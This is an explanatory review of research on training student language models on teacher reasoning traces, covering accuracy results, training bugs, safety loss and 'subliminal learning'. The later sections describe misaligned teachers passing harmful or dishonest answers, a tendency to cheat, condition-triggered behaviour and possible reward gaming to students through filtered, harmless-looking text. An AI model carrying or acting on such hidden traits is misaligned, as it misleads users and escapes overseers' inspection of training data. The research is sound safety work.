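|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | 40.2 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| Teacher's | 39.0 | 70.4 | 38.8 | 61.0 | 51.6 |
| Teacher's, with entropy weighting | 39.3 | 70.9 | 33.8 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
| ConMix | 40.5 | 73.1 | 41.5 | 62.2 | 55.5 |
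| GeoMix | 40.6 | 72.7 | 42.0 | 62.7 | 55.1 |

The first two rows are a fairly direct test of the effect of authorship, since the student, the problems and the training settings are the same. When trained on the teacher's text instead of its own, the student scored 2.9 points lower on IFEval and 2.3 lower on MMLU, but one point higher on HellaSwag. The untrained student's scores aren't in the table, so we can't tell how much of any difference is forgetting.

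The blends beat the student's own text in average accuracy by only about as much as results vary between runs. Their gains in problems solved at least once, and on HellaSwag, are more convincing. Diao and colleagues' entropy weighting scored five points lower on IFEval than plain SFT on the same text. The teacher helped the smaller Qwen3-0.6B more. That model averaged 24.3 in mathematics after training on its own text, 26.4 on the teacher's and 27.2 on GeoMix's.

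A student can also be confidently wrong, so a method that relies on its confidence might preserve its errors. The researchers found 542 problems on which at least one of the student's most confident solutions was wrong. The student solved these 47.6% of the time, the teacher 77.7%, and both blends about 77%. The fourth root helps explain why the blends nearly matched the teacher, because it leaves the teacher a third of the weight even where the student is nearly certain.

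When the student trains on text it writes itself, α is the square of the scaled entropy, about 0.0003 in the example. In this setting, GeoMix averaged 36.9 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with 36.7 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 35.5 for ConMix. The paper's algebra reduces ConMix's gradient here to α times the gradient of the forward KL from the teacher, so ConMix is effectively another way of weighting positions.

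### Weights for traces that already exist

A developer with a fixed set of traces can still change how much each token counts in training. The standard statistical tool is importance weighting. If text is sampled from a distribution P but the average should be over Q, weighting each example by Q/P corrects the average. For a whole trace, this ratio is a product of thousands of factors and can be extremely large or small, so practical methods use simplified weights for individual tokens.

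*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which sets the unknown P to 1 and so weights each token by Q alone. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher's probabilities and uses Q/(Q + P), which always lies between 0 and 1. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses Q(1 − Q), which is highest when Q is 50%. The table applies these weights to the earlier positions, with invented teacher probabilities.

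| Position | Q | P | Entropy | Q alone | Q/(Q + P) | Q(1 − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Open choice | 1% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Confident conflict | 1% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All four rules nearly remove the confident conflict. They differ on the open choice, where a useful new idea is most likely to appear. Weighting by Q alone nearly removes that too, which the experiments suggest can hurt performance. In Diao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 66.5 in mathematics after ordinary SFT and 55.3 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

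Zhao and colleagues got much better results from it, partly because they changed the training text first. Their student model attempts each problem ten times, and one of its correct solutions replaces the expert's. If every attempt fails, the student is given the expert's solution and solves the problem again in its own way. The expert's solution stays in the training set only if this also fails. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of the final solutions were the student's unaided work, 24% were written by the student after it was given the expert's solution, and 16% were the expert's originals. The expert solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection with varied sources, rather than from a single teacher model.

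| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on the originals | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT on rewritten text | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| Weighting by Q, originals | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Weighting by Q, rewritten text | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Both changes help, and weighting helps more. The retellings had an average log-probability of −259 under the student, against −281 for the originals, so the student's text stayed fairly close to the expert's when the student read a solution first. With weighting, replacing only the solutions to problems the student could already solve raised the average from 36.6 to 38.8. The two versions of each solution in that comparison have different writers but both reach the right answer, though the student's may also be shorter or simpler.

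Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on traces from the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the student scored 42.6 on MATH500 with a plain prompt and 60.2 with the structured reasoning prompt used to produce the teacher's traces. SFT on those traces gave 58.0, which was lower than the untrained student's score with the structured prompt. The corrected weights gave 62.6, and an on-policy method gave 62.8.

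SFT did slightly better than prompting on one of three sets of harder problems from outside the training collections, and slightly worse on the other two. With the corrected weights, the student beat prompting on all three by 1.0 to 5.0 points, but the largest gain was on a set of only 40 problems.

### Worse first, then better

A student model with an established reasoning style can get worse and then recover within a single training run. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell at first, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped a little. They call these phases shift, readapt and overfit. Qwen3-8B showed a similar dip and recovery when trained on TESSY's traces.

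Longer answers may explain part of the dip. After one epoch, the student's answers to mathematics problems averaged 9,966 tokens, compared with 659 before training and 6,132 in R1's traces. The student had apparently learned to reason at length like R1 before it learned when to stop.

The researchers then tested whether reinforcement learning repairs the damage. The table shows this student's results on AMC, AIME and MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge and reasoning). The tool-use scores are for LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct, which learned to call software functions.

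| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| One epoch of SFT | 42.5 | 8.5 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Best SFT run | 55.9 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| One epoch of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT run, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

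After a single epoch of SFT, reinforcement learning removed the damage, but the student did only about as well as it would have with reinforcement learning alone. Longer SFT gave the mathematics student a benefit that reinforcement learning alone did not, but the tool-use student still ended up a point worse than without the longer SFT.

CHORD, the researchers' own method, uses a loss that is 90% reinforcement learning and 10% SFT, with the SFT tokens weighted by Q(1 − Q). When they gave improbable tokens extra weight instead, the AMC score fell to 34.4, compared with 55.0 for reinforcement learning alone under the same settings. This is good evidence that a teacher's improbable tokens can do harm, at least when training emphasises them.

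The tool-use student scored 76.1 after SFT on R1's traces followed by reinforcement learning, and 77.7 when the SFT traces came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to the student's. The gap is small. Since both teachers are other models, the comparison bears on stylistic distance, not on whether the student or another model wrote the traces.

### A bug in the baselines

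Some of the damage in published comparisons came from software bugs. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found one in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Developers often split each batch into parts to save memory. With one common memory-saving setting, the library updated the weights using only the first part and silently dropped the rest. A second bug, in several training programs, gave too much weight to tokens in short responses.

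Fixing both software errors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on R1's traces from 48.3 to 54.0. With the corrected software, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the highest published average among five methods that mix the two kinds of training was 53.2. The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7 against 21.5.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran CHORD's SFT in LLaMA-Factory, one of the programs affected by the bugs. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose baselines may need checking, but did not rerun it. If the bugs weakened CHORD's SFT runs, the initial dip may be shallower or shorter than its results suggest.

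Scores in the corrected runs also improved outside mathematics, although the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. GPQA-Diamond rose from 24.6, the level expected from guessing, to 40.6, and MMLU-Pro rose from 50.2 to 55.1. Without the untrained model's scores on these tests, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain is recovered ability and how much is new.

### Format gains and altered problems

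A benchmark score can rise a lot without the student learning much mathematics. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions, repeated for 20 epochs. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 37.8 to 64.0. Ten examples can't have taught it much mathematics, so most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had but did not use with its usual output format. Adding thousands of examples did not consistently raise the average further.

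Zhao and colleagues' largest improvements and Limozin and colleagues' first set of results come from this same model, so part of what looks like better learning from a teacher may be better formatting. But the effect depends on the student. Ten examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 3.6 to 11.2 on a slightly larger set of tests, so formatting is a less likely explanation for its gains elsewhere.

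Changing the problems is a more direct test of brittleness. Yang, Huang and colleagues cite two such tests. In one, researchers rewrote mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer worked, and scores fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 for a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other, changing the numbers in school-level word problems lowered the score of every model tested. These results show that reasoning models in general rely partly on familiar surface features. Finding out whether a teacher's traces increase or reduce that reliance would require giving the altered problems to the same student before and after training, and to a copy trained on its own traces.

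### Bias, privacy and refusal

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, protect private information and avoid offensive text. Traces about mathematics do nothing to maintain these behaviors. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-trained models. They sorted the reasoning models into three groups by training method. The figures below are percentages averaged over each group.

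| | Instruction-trained | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, prompt forbids it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct on simple moral questions | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refused simple moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

SFT and distillation had opposite effects on privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal details, instruction-trained models leaked them 22.4% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the SFT group and 5.1% for the distilled group. On a set of requests designed to draw out harmful answers, the distilled models scored 20% for safety, compared with 80% for their baselines.

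The group labels are misleading. The SFT group includes s1.1, which was trained on about a thousand of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the distillation group includes DeepSeek's own students, which also learned from R1 through SFT. One likely reason they differ is that DeepSeek's much larger training set included general tasks as well as reasoning. The RL group includes DeepScaleR, which began as one of DeepSeek's distilled students, so its bias may come partly from the earlier distillation.

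The baselines are imperfect too. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student is compared with an instruction-trained model, but it began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that had no safety habits to lose. The SFT group's refusal rate also calls for some caution, because it and the rate of correct answers add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same responses.

Kini and colleagues propose that the changes result from how far a model has drifted from its baseline, which they measure with KL divergence. The s1.1 model had the largest divergence and some of the worst results. But on the toxicity prompts, DeepSeek's student diverged slightly more than DeepScaleR (357 against 346), even though the distilled group was much less toxic than the RL group. Their measure also sums over every token of a response, so models that write long traces get high values even if each token differs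 only a little. The audit includes no model trained on its own traces, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from R1 having written the traces and how much from long training on reasoning alone, whoever wrote it.

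## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

A student can pick up a trait that leaves no visible sign in the teacher's text. Alex Cloud and colleagues, from Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI, reported this in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. The effects covered so far come instead from features a reader could find in the text, such as its phrasing, length or lack of refusals.

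Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes the researchers' best-known experiment. The researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed every reply that broke a strict format. They then trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the remaining lists, and it developed a measurable preference for owls. Training on number lists does little harm to a student's mathematics, so ordinary capability tests would not reveal the change.

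Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B and 100,000 number lists per teacher. When asked which animal it loves, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers. Students of a teacher prompted to love cats did so in 42%, but students of a teacher prompted to hate cats also did so in 39%. They had apparently learned the topic but not the attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher was prompted to love it and 3% when it was prompted to hate it.

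### Misaligned teachers and mathematics traces

Another of the founding experiments used reasoning traces. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be misaligned, so that it gave harmful or dishonest answers, and had it write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed every trace that a judge model scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment, which left solutions that looked correct and harmless. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining traces and asked it open-ended questions. Some of its answers were misaligned, although the traces contained only mathematics.

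Control students, trained on similar traces from aligned teachers, did not behave this way. This control matters because training on reasoning may weaken a model's safety behavior regardless of who wrote it, a possibility that Kini and colleagues' audit did not rule out. Both groups trained on the same kind of text, but their teachers differed in alignment.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that the filter missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't match them to traits better than chance. That is a good answer for number lists, but a leak is harder to rule out for the traces, because a worked solution leaves more room for a careless step or an odd tone, and a cut-off of 78 doesn't require a perfect score.

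In a comparable experiment, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. These teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers to 83.3% of the test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Copies of the original trained on the teachers' solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, did so on 25.6% of questions. Copies trained on the teachers' replies to general prompts, after a filter removed the misaligned ones, did so on 57.6%, although the mathematics set was more than six times as large.

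So mathematics seems to transmit traits fairly poorly, but a rise to 25.6% is still large. The 6.7% figure comes from a model with no further training, so the mathematics training itself could have caused some of the rise. Cloud and colleagues' control is better evidence that the teacher's alignment matters.

### Why one gradient step carries the trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs also moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour on other inputs, or at least not away from it.

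A simplified version, with squared error as the imitation loss, shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small step down L, so its weights are θ + d, where d = −ε∇L. Now take an unrelated prompt, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on that prompt change with the weights. The teacher's outputs there differ from the student's by about Jd. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

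s = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The student's trait loss therefore changes by about

∇L · s = −(1/ε) d · s = −(η/ε) ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the trait loss can't rise, whatever the prompt. It stays the same only if Jd is zero, meaning the trait didn't change the teacher's outputs on that prompt.

This argument depends on the shared starting point. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, an owl score of a + b, and an output of 2a − b on a number prompt. The teacher adds 0.1 to each weight, which raises its number output by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a student copy steps towards that output by raising a by 0.02 and lowering b by 0.01, so its owl score rises by 0.01. A different model, whose number output is a − 2b, responds to the same target by raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.02, so its owl score falls by 0.01.

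The theorem covers only one training step. Real training takes hundreds or thousands, and after the first the student is no longer at the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the argument still holds over many steps in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits through ten of its outputs. The student started from the same weights but was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which did not represent digits, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average.

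The gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles, but the small improvements added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The helpful part accounts for the student's success, although the test is a little one-sided because they left in the steps that harmed digit recognition, which would lower accuracy.

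### Transfer between different models

In the original study, data from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. This is also evidence against the data containing readable hints about owls, since those should affect any student. But the comparison tested an animal preference, so it can't settle the doubt about the mathematics traces.

The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different weights, but it does not rule it out, and researchers have since found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used two families of small base models, Pythia and OLMo, for which they could vary the initial random weights and the pretraining data separately. Students trained on number lists written by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students trained on lists from models without the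 preference.

The table shows how many student runs gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control run did. The last column gives the median gain over a matched control within that group, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
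| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successful runs than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model. But the gains between different models are small, and the last column includes only runs that beat the controls. The strongest transfer between Pythia models also tended to need long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. Sharing a base model therefore still makes a very large difference for number lists.

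Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Reasoning traces are closer to prose, so the weak results for numbers may understate the risk for traces. It is also less clear that a trait passed on this way would be hidden from a careful reader.

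### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem explains why a trait can pass but not which parts of the text carry it. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. As Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) summarise the idea in *Subliminal Steering*, the context settles most tokens, but when several continuations are about equally plausible, a small bias can decide between them. A teacher that prefers owls might write 412 where one that prefers cats would write 638. Each choice is meaningless to a reader, but thousands of them push the student's weights in a consistent direction. Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss removes most of the transfer.

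In some models, much of the trait may pass through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher opened its reply with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-trained models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

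A biased teacher may not be necessary. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and shifted their favourite animal just by leaving chosen numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds. This suggests the links between numbers and animals are accidental and specific to a particular set of weights.

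The other main account describes what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, and adding it while the model runs shifts the model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activations, and called the average change the teacher's vector. Fine-tuning the student on number lists moved its activations in a direction closely aligned with that vector.

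When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, its students showed almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the trait still passed to the students. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could induce directly also tended to pass through number lists (a correlation of 0.75).

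The two accounts are compatible because the vector changes the teacher's choices at open positions, and the student can predict those choices better by learning the same vector. This also helps explain why traits transfer weakly between models, since each model represents an animal by a different direction. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

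### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer of animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B rose with LoRA rank and then fell. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. The original model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, the student of a teacher that preferred wolves named one in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the default system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

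Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, and only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its past gradients. With plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients outweighed the small, steady push towards the teacher's vector.

These findings sit oddly with the theorem, which describes plain gradient descent on all the weights. Other researchers have since found transfer under those conditions:

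| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | All weights trained | Plain gradient descent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Mostly a system prompt | No | No | – |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No | Yes | – |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Part of the disagreement is about signal strength. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector specifically to produce the trait and applied it as strongly as the number task allowed, which transferred the trait much more reliably than a prompt did. The learning rate also matters. For Qwen they used a rate of 0.3 with plain gradient descent, 1,500 times their rate with Adam, so an experiment at a more usual rate could easily miss the effect. They also cite Lawrence Feng, who found transfer at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning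 rate and the amount of data for each.

LoRA is therefore not necessary, and "artefact" is too strong a word. But Tang and colleagues' result with both conditions together comes from a 160-million-parameter base model, and no study in the table has shown the same for a large chat model with a trait from a prompt. Nief and colleagues' evidence still supports the narrower claim that prompt-based preferences pass unreliably through number lists and may disappear when the rank or the system prompt changes.

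### When the student writes the text

Askin and colleagues showed in May 2026 that on-policy distillation does not block hidden traits, even though the student writes every token and the teacher only scores it. The traits therefore don't pass only through the teacher's text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from their Llama students after training with two kinds of prompts. Before training, the share was 6.7%.

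| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Teacher's text, with its full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The teacher's scores can carry the trait. Suppose the trait raises the teacher's probability for some harmless word from 10% to 12%. Each time the student writes that word, the reward is higher by ln 1.2, or about 0.18, and training makes the word slightly more common. These rewards pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, even though the text looks harmless.

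Training might also have reinforced a few bad answers that the student wrote by chance. Askin and colleagues tested this by removing misaligned answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples, but the student ended up just as misaligned as it did without the filtering.

In another experiment with Qwen3-14B, one misaligned model wrote the text and another, the teacher, supplied the probabilities. When the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the text. When the teacher was misaligned on sports summaries, the figure was 13% or 16%, depending on which model had written the text. The teacher's probabilities therefore mattered far more than which model wrote the text. This effect can also help developers, since an aligned teacher restored misaligned students to nearly their original behaviour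 with all three training methods.

Tang and colleagues also found on-policy transfer between different models, in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Some of this transfer is easy to explain, because the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A teacher that preferred bears could therefore raise the student's probability for "bear" directly, even where the text never mentioned one. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

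A single score for each whole response can be enough to transfer a trait very weakly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal rewarded its responses. The student's preferences shifted towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shift was typically only a few per cent in relative likelihood, with little or no change in the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

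### Beyond simple preferences

A model can already express an animal preference or a general tendency to misbehave if a prompt asks for it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) reported that more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. The students partly acquired skills that the teacher had needed special training to learn, behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and a tendency to cheat at a task. The training data had no visible connection to any of these.

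The students always fell short of their teachers, and the results depended on the details of training. The hardest skill transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. In every case, teacher and student came from the same base model. A single steering vector reproduced only a narrower version of the skills the student had learned, so Blank and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't cover everything that can transfer this way.

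### Familiar text from a close relative

The evidence on reasoning favours teachers whose text is familiar to the student, and the pirate experiment suggests that a copy of the student under another prompt can teach it without harming its reasoning. But many of the experiments on hidden traits make their teachers this way, and such teachers most readily pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

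Filtering out tokens that the student would rarely produce is unlikely to help prevent hidden traits from passing to it. Reverse Speculative Decoding, for example, would keep most divergence tokens, because each is often one of several tokens that the student could plausibly produce.

A large and a small Qwen model may write alike, but they can't share starting weights because they differ in size. The Pythia results suggest that number lists transfer hidden traits much less between models of different sizes in the same family than between copies of one model, though these results come from very small models and a narrow kind of text. A teacher from the student's family but of a different size might therefore provide familiar reasoning with less transfer of hidden traits. Testing this would require measuring both reasoning and hidden traits in the same students, which none of these experiments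 did.

DeepSeek's students were Qwen and Llama models that shared no weights with R1, so this route was probably weak for them. The risk is greater in procedures like Thinking Machines' distillation of a model trained by reinforcement learning into a fresh copy of its own base. If the teacher had also learned to game its rewards, the copy might have acquired the same habit, and inspecting the training text would not reliably have revealed it. A developer would have to test the teacher's behaviour before distillation and the student's afterwards.

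## Medical questions: better answers, less accurate reasoning

Even without a hidden trait, a student's reasoning can get worse in ways its answers don't reveal. A multiple-choice medical question has one correct answer, but the reasoning behind it includes many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses, and several can be false even when the answer is correct. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, although experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces.

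Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, tested whether distillation makes such errors more common. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solutions to questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these solutions with LoRA and tested it on 1,273 other questions. All figures in the table are percentages. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

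| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Calibration error | 9.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Reasoning steps judged wrong | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would call the training a success.

### Judging one step at a time

The researchers took one trace per question and split it at its numbered items, or at paragraphs if it had none. Another model, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, then judged each step separately. Its prompt contained only the question, the options, the right answer and that step, so a persuasive overall argument could not affect the label. The researchers told it to ignore tone, fluency and confidence, and to label the step's factual content correct, wrong or uncertain.

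The error rate excludes uncertain steps, which made up about 9% of the total. Of the trained student's remaining 8,171 steps, 4,113 (50.3%) were wrong. This rate measures trace accuracy (whether the statements are true), not whether the student's answer depends on them.

The number of wrong steps rose less sharply than the error rate. The average trace went from 2.4 wrong steps to 3.2, while its correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. If the trained student had written as many correct steps as before, its error rate would have risen only to about 37%.

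The measured error rate depends heavily on the method. When Jiang and colleagues cut the traces into sentence chunks, the untrained student's error rate roughly doubled to 60.1%, because a chunk with several claims counts as wrong if any of them is. Model judges also miss errors. *BrainTRACE* (2026) compared a model that judged reasoning about brain scans with two neuroradiologists. The model raised no false alarms but caught only about half of the critical errors that each specialist found.

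This kind of mistake does less harm to a comparison. Suppose the true error rates are 40% before training and 60% after it, and the judge misses half of all errors. It will report 20% and 30%, which halves the gap but still shows an increase. The comparison fails only if the judge treats the two students' writing differently, for instance by being stricter with confident prose.

### Checks on the comparison

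Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit in several ways, mostly on the first 500 questions:

| Version of the audit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Only questions both versions answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 |
| Judge not shown the right answer | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Traces cut into sentence chunks | 60.1 | 77.5 |
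| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2 | 26.0 |
| Clinician as judge | 27.4 | 40.7 |

The second row matters most to developers who filter traces by their final answers. It suggests that such a filter would still let through far more false steps from the trained student than from the untrained one.

The untrained student often numbered its steps, while the trained one wrote smoother prose. Kimi swapped the styles by rewriting the untrained student's steps as prose and the trained student's prose as a numbered outline, and the gap remained. Kimi also checked and judged the rewrites, so the test isn't fully independent. Style can sway a judge. With GLM-4-32B as judge, the gap was 14.3 points when the prompt didn't say to ignore style and 7.7 points when it did.

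The two smaller judges provide weaker support than their results in the table imply, because they labeled between half and three-quarters of the steps uncertain. If all those steps count as correct, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi's gap stays at about 18 points whether its uncertain steps count as correct or as wrong, so the estimate of the effect's size depends almost entirely on Kimi.

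That makes the clinician's review valuable. A clinical expert judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and most of the errors flagged were plain medical falsehoods. The teacher's steps had by far the lowest error rate, at 2.4%. But if the steps were divided evenly among the three sources, there were only about 50 from each, and chance alone could produce a 13-point gap between groups that small. The review found a difference in the same direction as Kimi did, but it can't establish how large the difference is.

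Showing Kimi the right answer did distort one finding. Among steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, the error rate appeared to double, from 31.1% to 61.8%. When Kimi judged the steps without the right answer, and was told not to penalize a step just for considering an alternative, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the answer shown, Kimi had probably marked some reasonable suspicions as errors because they turned out not to be the diagnosis.

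The student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after training as before, so readers would get little warning of the extra errors. Steps with these words were still more likely to be wrong than steps without them, but both kinds were wrong more often than before training.

### Where the better answers came from

To explain the rise in accuracy, Jiang and colleagues ranked each question's four options by how often the untrained student chose them in 64 answers. When the correct option ranked first, taking a vote over those answers already gave the right result.

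| Place of the right option before training | Questions | Change in its share of answers (points) | Votes that became right | Votes that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 | – | 40 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | – |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | – |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | – |
| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | – |

Of the 159 votes that became right, 123 were on questions where the right option had come second before training. If the student had given a wrong option 34 times and the right one 26 times, training would only have to move five answers from the wrong option to the right one to reverse the result. Training rarely changed the outcome on questions where the student had never chosen the right option.

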